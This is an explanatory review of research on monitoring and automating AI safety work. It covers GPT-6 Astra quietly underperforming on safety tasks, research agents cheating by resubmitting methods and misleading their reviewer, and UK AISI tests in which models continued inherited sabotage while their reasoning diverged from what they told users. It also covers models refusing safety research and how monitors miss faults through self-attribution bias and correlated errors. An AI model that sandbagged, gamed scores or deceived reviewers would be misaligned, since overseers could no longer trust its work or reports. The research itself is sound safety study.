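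OpenAI confirmed the problem by giving Astra matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two. Most of Astra's gap remained after the researchers removed every session in which it openly refused or wrote that it would withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when they also removed sessions in which its reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt.

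The motive may be fairly innocent: Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but is reluctant to refuse outright. The motive makes little difference to monitoring. In employees' everyday use of Codex, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. A monitor could find those cases by reading the transcripts, but not the other cases of underperformance, because each looks like an ordinary poor result and the pattern appears only in a comparison of many matched tasks.

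The change in how much models write down also makes trends in alerts hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training and deployment as a way to measure alignment, along with fixed evaluations and adversarial auditing. If a new version of the coding agent triggers half as many alerts as the old one, it may be cheating half as often, or cheating just as often and writing less about it. The company can tell which by also counting something that doesn't depend on the agent's written reasoning, such as merges that removed a test without an engineer's approval. If alerts fall by half and that count stays the same, the agent is cheating as often as before and the monitor is catching less of it.

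## AI systems that research and apply fixes

Suppose the audit was right that the coding agent cheats in about 2.6% of test scenarios, mostly by deleting tests. The company can add a rule to the repository that blocks the deletion, but the agent may then find another way around a failing test. To make the agent less inclined to cheat, the company has to train it further. Nobody knows in advance which training will work, so a researcher has to try something, measure the result, check that nothing else broke, and try again.

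A *research agent* is an AI system that runs this loop itself. It receives a description of the failure and a way to score how bad it is. It reads earlier research, chooses a method, writes the training data and code, trains a copy of the model, and submits the copy for scoring. It then uses the score to guide its next attempt. When the search ends, the company scores the best copy on cases the agent never saw, because after 150 attempts at one test the agent may have found a change that improves only that test.

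Anthropic and its fellowship programme have produced several research agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that trains sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks out of models with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the broadest of these studies.

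### Ten failures to fix

Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks on which the agents should improve the model's scores, and kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

| Failure | What the model does | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
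| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Longer conversations built on a false assumption |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool output | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for needless advantage | Unseen text-adventure games |
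| Deception | Contradicts, under pressure, an answer it gives otherwise | New situations that reward deception |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under EU data protection law |
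| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't change the paper once the results were in. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

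The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the fix closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model behaves well in 60% of cases before a fix and 90% after it, the fix has closed 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A fix that closes 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 38%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

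According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the best fixes closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On the hidden tests, the top-scoring fix beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also applied selected fixes to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. In their Petri audits, the fixed models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation. The agents seem to need several benchmarks, because when they had only one to improve, the result didn't carry over to other tests.

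### The methods were mostly familiar

The agents' methods were usually close to published research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The agents' advantage came from trying many variations of such methods and keeping what worked.

The winning fix for deception is a good example. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, could name Australia's capital correctly but might contradict itself if the user offered a tip for a different answer. Training it to give the same answer with or without such pressure might also teach it to contradict or ignore anything a user adds, including legitimate instructions. The agent therefore wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for one planted statement, true in one and false in the other. It trained the model to correct the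 false statement and continue from the true one, so the model had to rely on whether the statement was true to choose its response.

Chen and colleagues also ran two searches that accepted only methods an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary searches. In Petri audits, the novel fix for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel fix for sycophancy did worse.

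### Side effects

Training a model to refuse every request makes it hard to jailbreak but useless. To guard against such fixes, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the model's score on any of these was clearly lower than before, meaning the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

That check misses quite large losses. If a model follows 70% of 200 instructions before the fix, the interval runs from about 64% to 76%. If it follows 59% afterwards, the interval runs from about 52% to 66%. The intervals overlap, so the fix passes despite an 11-point drop.

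Losses of about that size did occur. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning fixes, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Any single drop could be chance, but a drop with all ten fixes probably isn't. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points with the fix for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged. Anthropic therefore overstates the result when it claims improvements "without degrading capabilities" in its summary.

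Chen and colleagues originally titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that the fixes preserved general capability. The revised version limits the title to well-characterised failures and says that capability was "largely" preserved. Both changes fit the data better. A company might be no safer with a coding agent that leaves tests alone but ignores instructions such as "don't touch the payments code" more often than before.

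### Ideas from 28 human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

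On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best results from several searches, each with many attempts, while the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. That proposal used the same core idea as the winning fix, which was to train the model to stick to its own honest answers.

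Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see a result and try again, while the human researchers couldn't. That is a serious handicap when a poor result on one benchmark can reduce the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

Taking the best of about 150 attempts also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear to close about 58%. Chen and colleagues mention this bias, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the people they recruited.

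They see the result as support for dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Cost is a good argument for this, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

Thirty searches that gave the agents a human idea to start from did about as well as 30 that didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But every search also began with a survey of human research, so the result shows only that one more human idea adds little when the problem is already well studied.

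### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiment, the agents were far more capable than the small models they fixed, but developers will eventually want today's models to help align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the research agent and a slightly more capable early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the target. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models.

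In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison isn't very informative, because the agent only had to improve ten measured behaviours, while a released model has to behave well in many other ways. The 65% is also the score on a Petri audit that the agent was trying to maximize, whereas the main experiment used Petri as a separate check.

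### Cheating by the research agents

Research agents can cheat on their tasks. In earlier work, Anthropic found that Claude had extracted test answers from a remote server and picked out favourable results. Chen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 review the records of all 1,601 methods, and it confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%).

In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one, a lucky resubmission, ranked among the top three methods for the failure it was meant to fix, and none became a reported result.

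The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the reviewer found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the reviewer found most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its cheating attempts in its reasoning. That may not remain true of newer models, as the previous section explained. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Failures without a benchmark

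All ten failures had names and public benchmarks before the first agent started work. The results are good evidence that AI can fix failures people have already measured, but not that it can find unmeasured ones, where a research agent would have no score to work towards.

Even the hidden tests were fairly close to the visible ones, because Chen and colleagues required each hidden test to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were improving. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, as different mechanisms, so a fix for the first might do nothing for the second. The reward-hacking benchmarks didn't involve deleting software tests, so the company would have to build its own measure of that behavior before it could use a research agent.

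Suppose the research agent finds training that cuts the coding agent's test deletion from 2.6% to 0.3%. The coding agent might leave the tests in place but write code that recognises when a test is running. If the company measures only deletions, the training looks successful. An auditing agent or a person reading transcripts might notice the new behaviour, and the company could then measure it and start another search for a fix.

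As future work, Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to automate more of that discovery. One is a model that predicts a new system's failures from its training and from the failures of earlier versions. The other is a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment slow. Nobody has checked whether the existing fixes still work after extensive further reinforcement learning.

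### Research without a score to raise

Deciding what to measure is open-ended research, and agents have done much worse at that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers. The papers were unpublished, so neither agent could look up the answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Kirgis and colleagues then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as conference reviewers.

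Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used, and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers. The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the researchers' first ideas. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, discarded them too soon and settled for weaker ones. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting the change, failed, and argued that no such detector could exist, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

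Criticism didn't help the agents much. Their AI reviewer raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers and never recommended acceptance. The agents needed a new approach, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The lack of a score probably explains much of the difference in results, though the two studies also differ in many other ways, including the number of attempts and the kind of judge. An agent trying to improve a benchmark score learns within the hour whether its latest idea worked, while an agent writing a paper has to judge for itself whether an experiment was convincing or whether to abandon a whole line of work.

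Two papers are a tiny sample, and only one of them is closely related to AI safety. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A second attempt at the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, although that agent found better data and ran out of money after two days, whereas the first agent left money unspent.

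OpenAI's figures from everyday work fall between those of these two studies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents did 3.1 workdays' work for every workday by a human researcher. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

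That figure leaves out failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, people would have stepped in on more than 30 of the successes, and the agents would have completed fewer than 30 alone. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded uncertain outcomes. The figures cover research of all kinds, so they don't show how much help agents need with safety work. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

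### The argument for using AI on safety anyway

*AI for AI safety*, by Joe Carlsmith, makes the best-known case for automating this work. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic on the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, argues that society should direct the labour of advanced AI systems towards safety in particular. If AI speeds up the work of making models more capable while people alone do safety research, the safety research will fall behind.

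Using AI systems for alignment research seems circular, since nobody should trust a system with that work until they know it is aligned. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes starting with empirical work, where experiments give some feedback. Developers could check an AI system's output or examine how the system produced it. They would then use AI systems to improve both kinds of checking, for example by testing ways to detect deception or to help people supervise work they don't fully understand. With better checks, they could give the systems harder conceptual questions. Carlsmith thinks this has "a real shot" but could fail in many ways.

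The study by Chen and colleagues supports the first step, since their agents did useful empirical work that other tests could check. It supports the later steps much less, because improving the checks is harder to score than reducing sycophancy.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* at the forum LessWrong objects that AI may always speed up capability research more easily than alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure capability by results such as revenue, and can recover from a failed attempt. To assess alignment, they have to rely on fallible human judgement, and they may not get a second try if they fail.

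Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how safety research could go wrong even if the AI researcher has no bad intentions. Their concern is that it will produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that nobody notices. They give four reasons why this is likely to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones:

- Selection favours hidden errors. If reviewers reject every argument with a mistake they can see, the mistakes that remain will be the ones they can't see.
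- AI mistakes may not resemble human mistakes, so experienced reviewers may look in the wrong places.
- The research may rely on arguments that people can't evaluate.
- AI researchers that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes.

These are arguments rather than measurements, and the Kirgis case studies offer mixed evidence on them. The agents drew conclusions that their experiments couldn't support, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect, but human experts and the AI reviewer both noticed the problem. Those experts had spent months on the same questions, though, and few reviewers of automated research will know the work they review that well.

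### Would a model sabotage safety research?

A misaligned AI researcher could also do the work badly on purpose, for instance to keep its successor from becoming easier to control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested for this by giving models simulated safety research inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage in an early round with four models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part, citing concerns about the research or about being involved in their own training.

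UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a larger round of tests from April 2026, with four newer Claude models and 297 scenarios. Again, none of the models started to sabotage the research, and the two newest, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, almost never refused to help.

UK AISI also tested what models do when they take over work in which sabotage has already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model might rarely inherit such work in practice, but it could happen when several agents share a project.

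UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the models never sabotage work. Even if the 297 scenarios were a fair sample of real work, finding no sabotage in one run of each would be consistent with a rate of up to about 1%. They may not be a fair sample, because every model could reliably tell them from real use when asked. UK AISI also looked for sabotage by having AI graders and people review transcripts, which would probably miss the kind of quiet underperformance that OpenAI later found in GPT-6 Astra by comparing matched tasks.

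## How fairly and accurately a model judges itself

A model can misjudge its own work without any wish to sabotage or deceive. Suppose the coding agent has removed a login test that still mattered, the company asks the same model to review the change, and the review passes it. At least four faults could produce that result:

| Fault | What went wrong in the review | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
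| Self-preference | The model rated its own change above an equally good or better one from elsewhere | Compare its choices with known right answers |
| Self-attribution bias | The model went easy on the removal because it appeared as its own earlier action | Show it the same change in a new conversation |
| Shared errors | The model sees nothing wrong with the removal, and neither do most other models | Give several models the same flaws and count those that all of them miss |
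| Poor self-knowledge | The model said that it never removes tests, and was mistaken | Compare what it says with what it does |

A model may be lenient towards its own actions, or it may make a mistake that it would make in any conversation. These problems need different remedies, because starting a new conversation may fix the leniency but won't fix the mistake.

### Recognising and preferring its own text

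The best-known early experiment on self-preference is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then saw pairs of unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. It had to pick the better summary in one task and the one it had written in the other.

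GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and the other two models also did better than chance. All three favored their own summaries too much. When two models compare the same pair of summaries, one written by each, the probabilities they assign to their own summary being better should add up to 100%. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance, GPT-3.5 should give its own 30%. The totals came to more than 100%, so the models can't all have been judging fairly.

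Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were over 90% accurate, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. The order of the two summaries also affected which one a model chose. Swapping them reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so Llama 2's choices depended much more on position than on authorship. The researchers averaged over both orders to cancel out this effect.

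A model might also prefer its own text without recognising it. Language models assign probabilities to words, and a model's own writing consists largely of words to which it gives high probability. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues (2024) that judge models give higher scores to text they rate as more probable. This could also explain why models favour text from others in the same family, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues reported in 2025, because related models probably give high probability to similar wording. If so, hiding the author's name from a judge won't help much, since the wording is still there.

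### Does the model deserve its own vote?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Comparing news summaries can't show whether this is so, because people can reasonably disagree about which summary is best. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers: mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions, and short programming tasks graded by tests. Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of seven other models.

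The models that answered best were also the best judges, and when they chose their own answers, they were right most of the time. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest performer, was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model and a rival answer 1,000 questions on which exactly one of them is right, and the model is right on 900. When it judges the answers, it picks its own on 880 of those 900 questions and on 86 of the 100 it got wrong. It is therefore correct about 91% of the time when it picks its own answer (880 out of 966), but it also approves 86% of its mistakes. This makes it a decent judge for a company choosing between two answers, but a very poor one for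 a company that wants its agent to catch its own mistakes.

Not all of those 86 votes need be favouritism. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to vote again. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of being better, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Only the remaining 20 points can come from authorship. (These are probabilities rather than final verdicts, so the 54% isn't comparable with the 86% that Chen and colleagues found, and it comes from only 20 wrong answers.)

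Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and in 44% of the experiments no self-preference remained or the bias reversed. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. That casts doubt on the 2024 result, although the new result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior.

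Some self-preference remained after the control. On the factual questions, it rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, from about 3 points in the smallest to 19 in the largest. It is also unclear whether reasoning before voting reduces a judge's self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it did, and that longer reasoning helped more. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with the control in place, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more after reasoning.

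If a coding agent approves its own mistake in a company's login page, the page is equally broken whether the agent favoured its own work or failed to detect the mistake. But if the main cause is failure to detect mistakes, adding a second model of similar ability will help little. The company would do better with a stronger judge or a test that runs the code.

### The same action, presented as the model's own

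A model can show self-preference when choosing between two pieces of work, and it can also judge a single piece differently depending on whose it seems to be. Tsui and colleagues (2025) found a "self-correction blind spot" in which models corrected errors that came from someone else but failed to correct identical errors in their own output.

Khullar and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looked for the same weakness in models that monitor their own actions. They kept the action the same and changed how the model encountered it:

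- **New conversation.** The action appears in a user's message, with no sign that the model produced it. This was the baseline.
- **Earlier turn.** The action appears as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on four main tasks. In the first, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. They used problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and checked whether each patch worked by running the software's own tests.

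In the second task, the researchers hid fake maintainer instructions in code comments, asking for something unsafe, such as an insecure way of running commands. They kept only the cases where the model obeyed, then asked it to rate the security risk of its patch or decide whether to approve it.

The other two tasks involved using a computer. In one, the model faced 200 prepared situations, half of them phishing or scam emails, and rated the risk of actions it had not actually taken. In the other, a model handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents to outsiders.

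The main measure for the patches was the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when they appeared in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when it rated them straight away in the same turn. Most of the change came from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches. An equal rise in every rating would not have affected the ranking.

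In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve their own unsafe patches when the patches appeared as their own work. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Some ratings moved in the other direction, but this was five to ten times rarer.

Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not all showed it on every task. The bias was weaker outside coding and computer use. In the published averages for rating the harmfulness of prepared essays, three of the ten models were more lenient towards essays presented as their own, and seven were harsher.

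### Why ordinary tests miss self-attribution bias

The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its score was 0.99 whether or not they were presented as its own. Across many pairs of models, ratings also rose most when a model judged its own patches. The computer-use situations were an exception, since ratings shifted there even though the researchers had written the actions in advance.

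Monitors are usually tested on a fixed collection of transcripts from other models, so the tests can miss a model's leniency toward its own work. Suppose a company has its agent rate each patch and blocks any that scores below 6. On broken patches from other models, the agent's ratings average 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the rule blocks about 91% of them. If the agent rates its own broken patches 1.5 points higher, the rule will block only 63% of those. The company would find this out only by testing the agent on patches it had just written.

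Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect. Khullar and colleagues tried baseline prompts that attributed the patch to the model, to another AI system or to nobody, and each model's average ratings usually varied by no more than half a point. However, when Panickssery and colleagues put false names on the summaries from one of their two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary that carried their own name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that labels bias judges, in both directions. The effect may depend on the task, since choosing between two competent summaries is partly a matter of taste, and a name can influence that choice more easily than it can influence the rating of a plainly unsafe patch.

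Copying the transcript into a new conversation and asking the question there reduced self-attribution bias, while giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably do so. A new conversation takes a little more compute than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation the model has already done, but the extra compute is worth it to avoid a monitor that approves bad patches.

Khullar and colleagues ran short, simple experiments. They did not test agents that had worked for hours, and they had few cases in which a model did something badly misaligned of its own accord. They note that the result looks like collusion, since a model passes work it would otherwise have flagged, but that the models involved are very unlikely to be scheming. An investigator who finds an agent excusing its own misconduct therefore can't conclude that the agent intended to hide anything.

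### The cost of shared errors

A model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it starts a new conversation, so the company could add a different model as a monitor to cover them. How much this helps depends on how often the two models miss the same problems.

Suppose each monitor misses a share p of problems, and write r for the correlation between their misses. If r is 0 the misses are unrelated, and if r is 1 the two monitors miss exactly the same problems. The share that both miss is

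p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two monitors each miss a fraction p of problems, and their misses have correlation r, then both miss the same problem with probability p² + rp(1 − p). The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single monitor's misses. If each monitor misses 10% of problems, both miss 1% when r is 0 and 5.5% when r is 0.5.

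Researchers have measured this correlation for judge models, and it is high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival developers.

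Applied to monitors that each miss 100 out of 1,000 harmful sessions, those correlations give:

| Correlation | Sessions both miss | First monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated misses) | 10 | 90 |
| 0.21 (small open models) | 29 | 71 |
| 0.39 (Kohli's nine models) | 45 | 55 |
| 0.56 (three leading models) | 60 | 40 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 100 | 0 |

The formula fits the published data well. The three leading models were each wrong about 8% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, two of them would both be wrong on 0.6% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, the formula predicts 4.8%, which is 7.4 times as many. Hossain and colleagues observed 7.7 times as many.

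When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, measured by how well the small open models did, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Questions that are hard for every model therefore seem to explain only a little of the overlap.

### Does another developer's model help?

Using a rival's model should at least reduce self-preference and self-attribution bias, but it helps much less with shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations among leading models, 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

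Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at many more models, using the answers of 349 on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes.

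A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A company that buys a monitor from a second supplier therefore can't assume it is getting a very different model.

Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors can look like favouritism. They had one model mark the others' answers by comparing them with its own. The model gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

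Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help for long. Statisticians express the worth of n correlated judges as the number of independent judges that would give an equally certain average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.39, Kohli's nine models are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges could not raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of those "errors" may be defensible. But even on the clearest items, where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges.

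Majority voting can therefore do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer. A company with several monitors can avoid this problem by investigating whenever any of them raises an alarm, but it must then handle every monitor's false alarms.

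Under that rule, a weaker monitor can be the better addition. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. If the company's main monitor misses 10% of problems, adding a second leading model that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.56, leaves 6% that both miss. Adding a small open model that misses 34%, the average error rate of such models in the study, leaves only about 4.4% with a correlation of 0.07. (When the miss rates p and q differ, the formula becomes pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).) The weaker model will probably also raise many more false alarms, so adding it makes sense only if somebody can check them.

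None of these correlations was measured on monitors looking for misconduct by agents, and they vary from task to task. The company can measure the correlation between its own monitors by testing them on planted flaws. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20 of 200 planted flaws, and 12 of those flaws are missed by both. The joint miss rate is then 6%, compared with 1% if the misses were independent, and the correlation is r = (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56.

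### Training models to confess

A company can also ask the agent what it did wrong, though training may have rewarded the agent for keeping quiet. OpenAI has tried to remove that incentive. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al.) describes asking a model, after its main answer, for a separate report that lists where it broke its instructions. The training rewards the report only for honesty, and the reward for the main answer stays the same whatever the model admits. A coding agent that deleted a test to get full marks would keep those marks and receive an additional reward for reporting the deletion.

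Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 this way. They found that it often confessed to faults that its main answer had left out, and that the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

The method has at least two weak points. If a judge model scores the confessions for honesty during training and overlooks a deleted test, the model being trained can earn full reward for a confession that doesn't mention the deletion. The model also confesses right after doing the work, in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the monitoring techniques that present the work as the model's own. Training for honesty may overcome the resulting leniency. A developer could test this by giving the same transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and counting the faults that only the copy reports.

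An agent's report on its own conduct is most useful when it admits a fault. If the coding agent cheats in 2.6% of sessions, confesses in 80% of those and falsely confesses in 1% of the rest, a confession raises the chance that it cheated to about 68%. If it doesn't confess, the chance falls only from 2.6% to 0.5%, and by less if the agent tends to stay silent about the worst cases. An agent also can't confess to a fault it doesn't know about.

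### What models know about themselves

Researchers say a language model introspects when it reports something about itself that it couldn't have worked out from its training text or the conversation. This is hard to establish, because a model can describe itself correctly by repeating what people have written about similar models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) briefly reviews four studies with encouraging but limited results.

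Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly. This ability is useful for deciding when a model should ask a person for help, but it could come from recognizing which topics are difficult rather than from any insight into the model's own workings.

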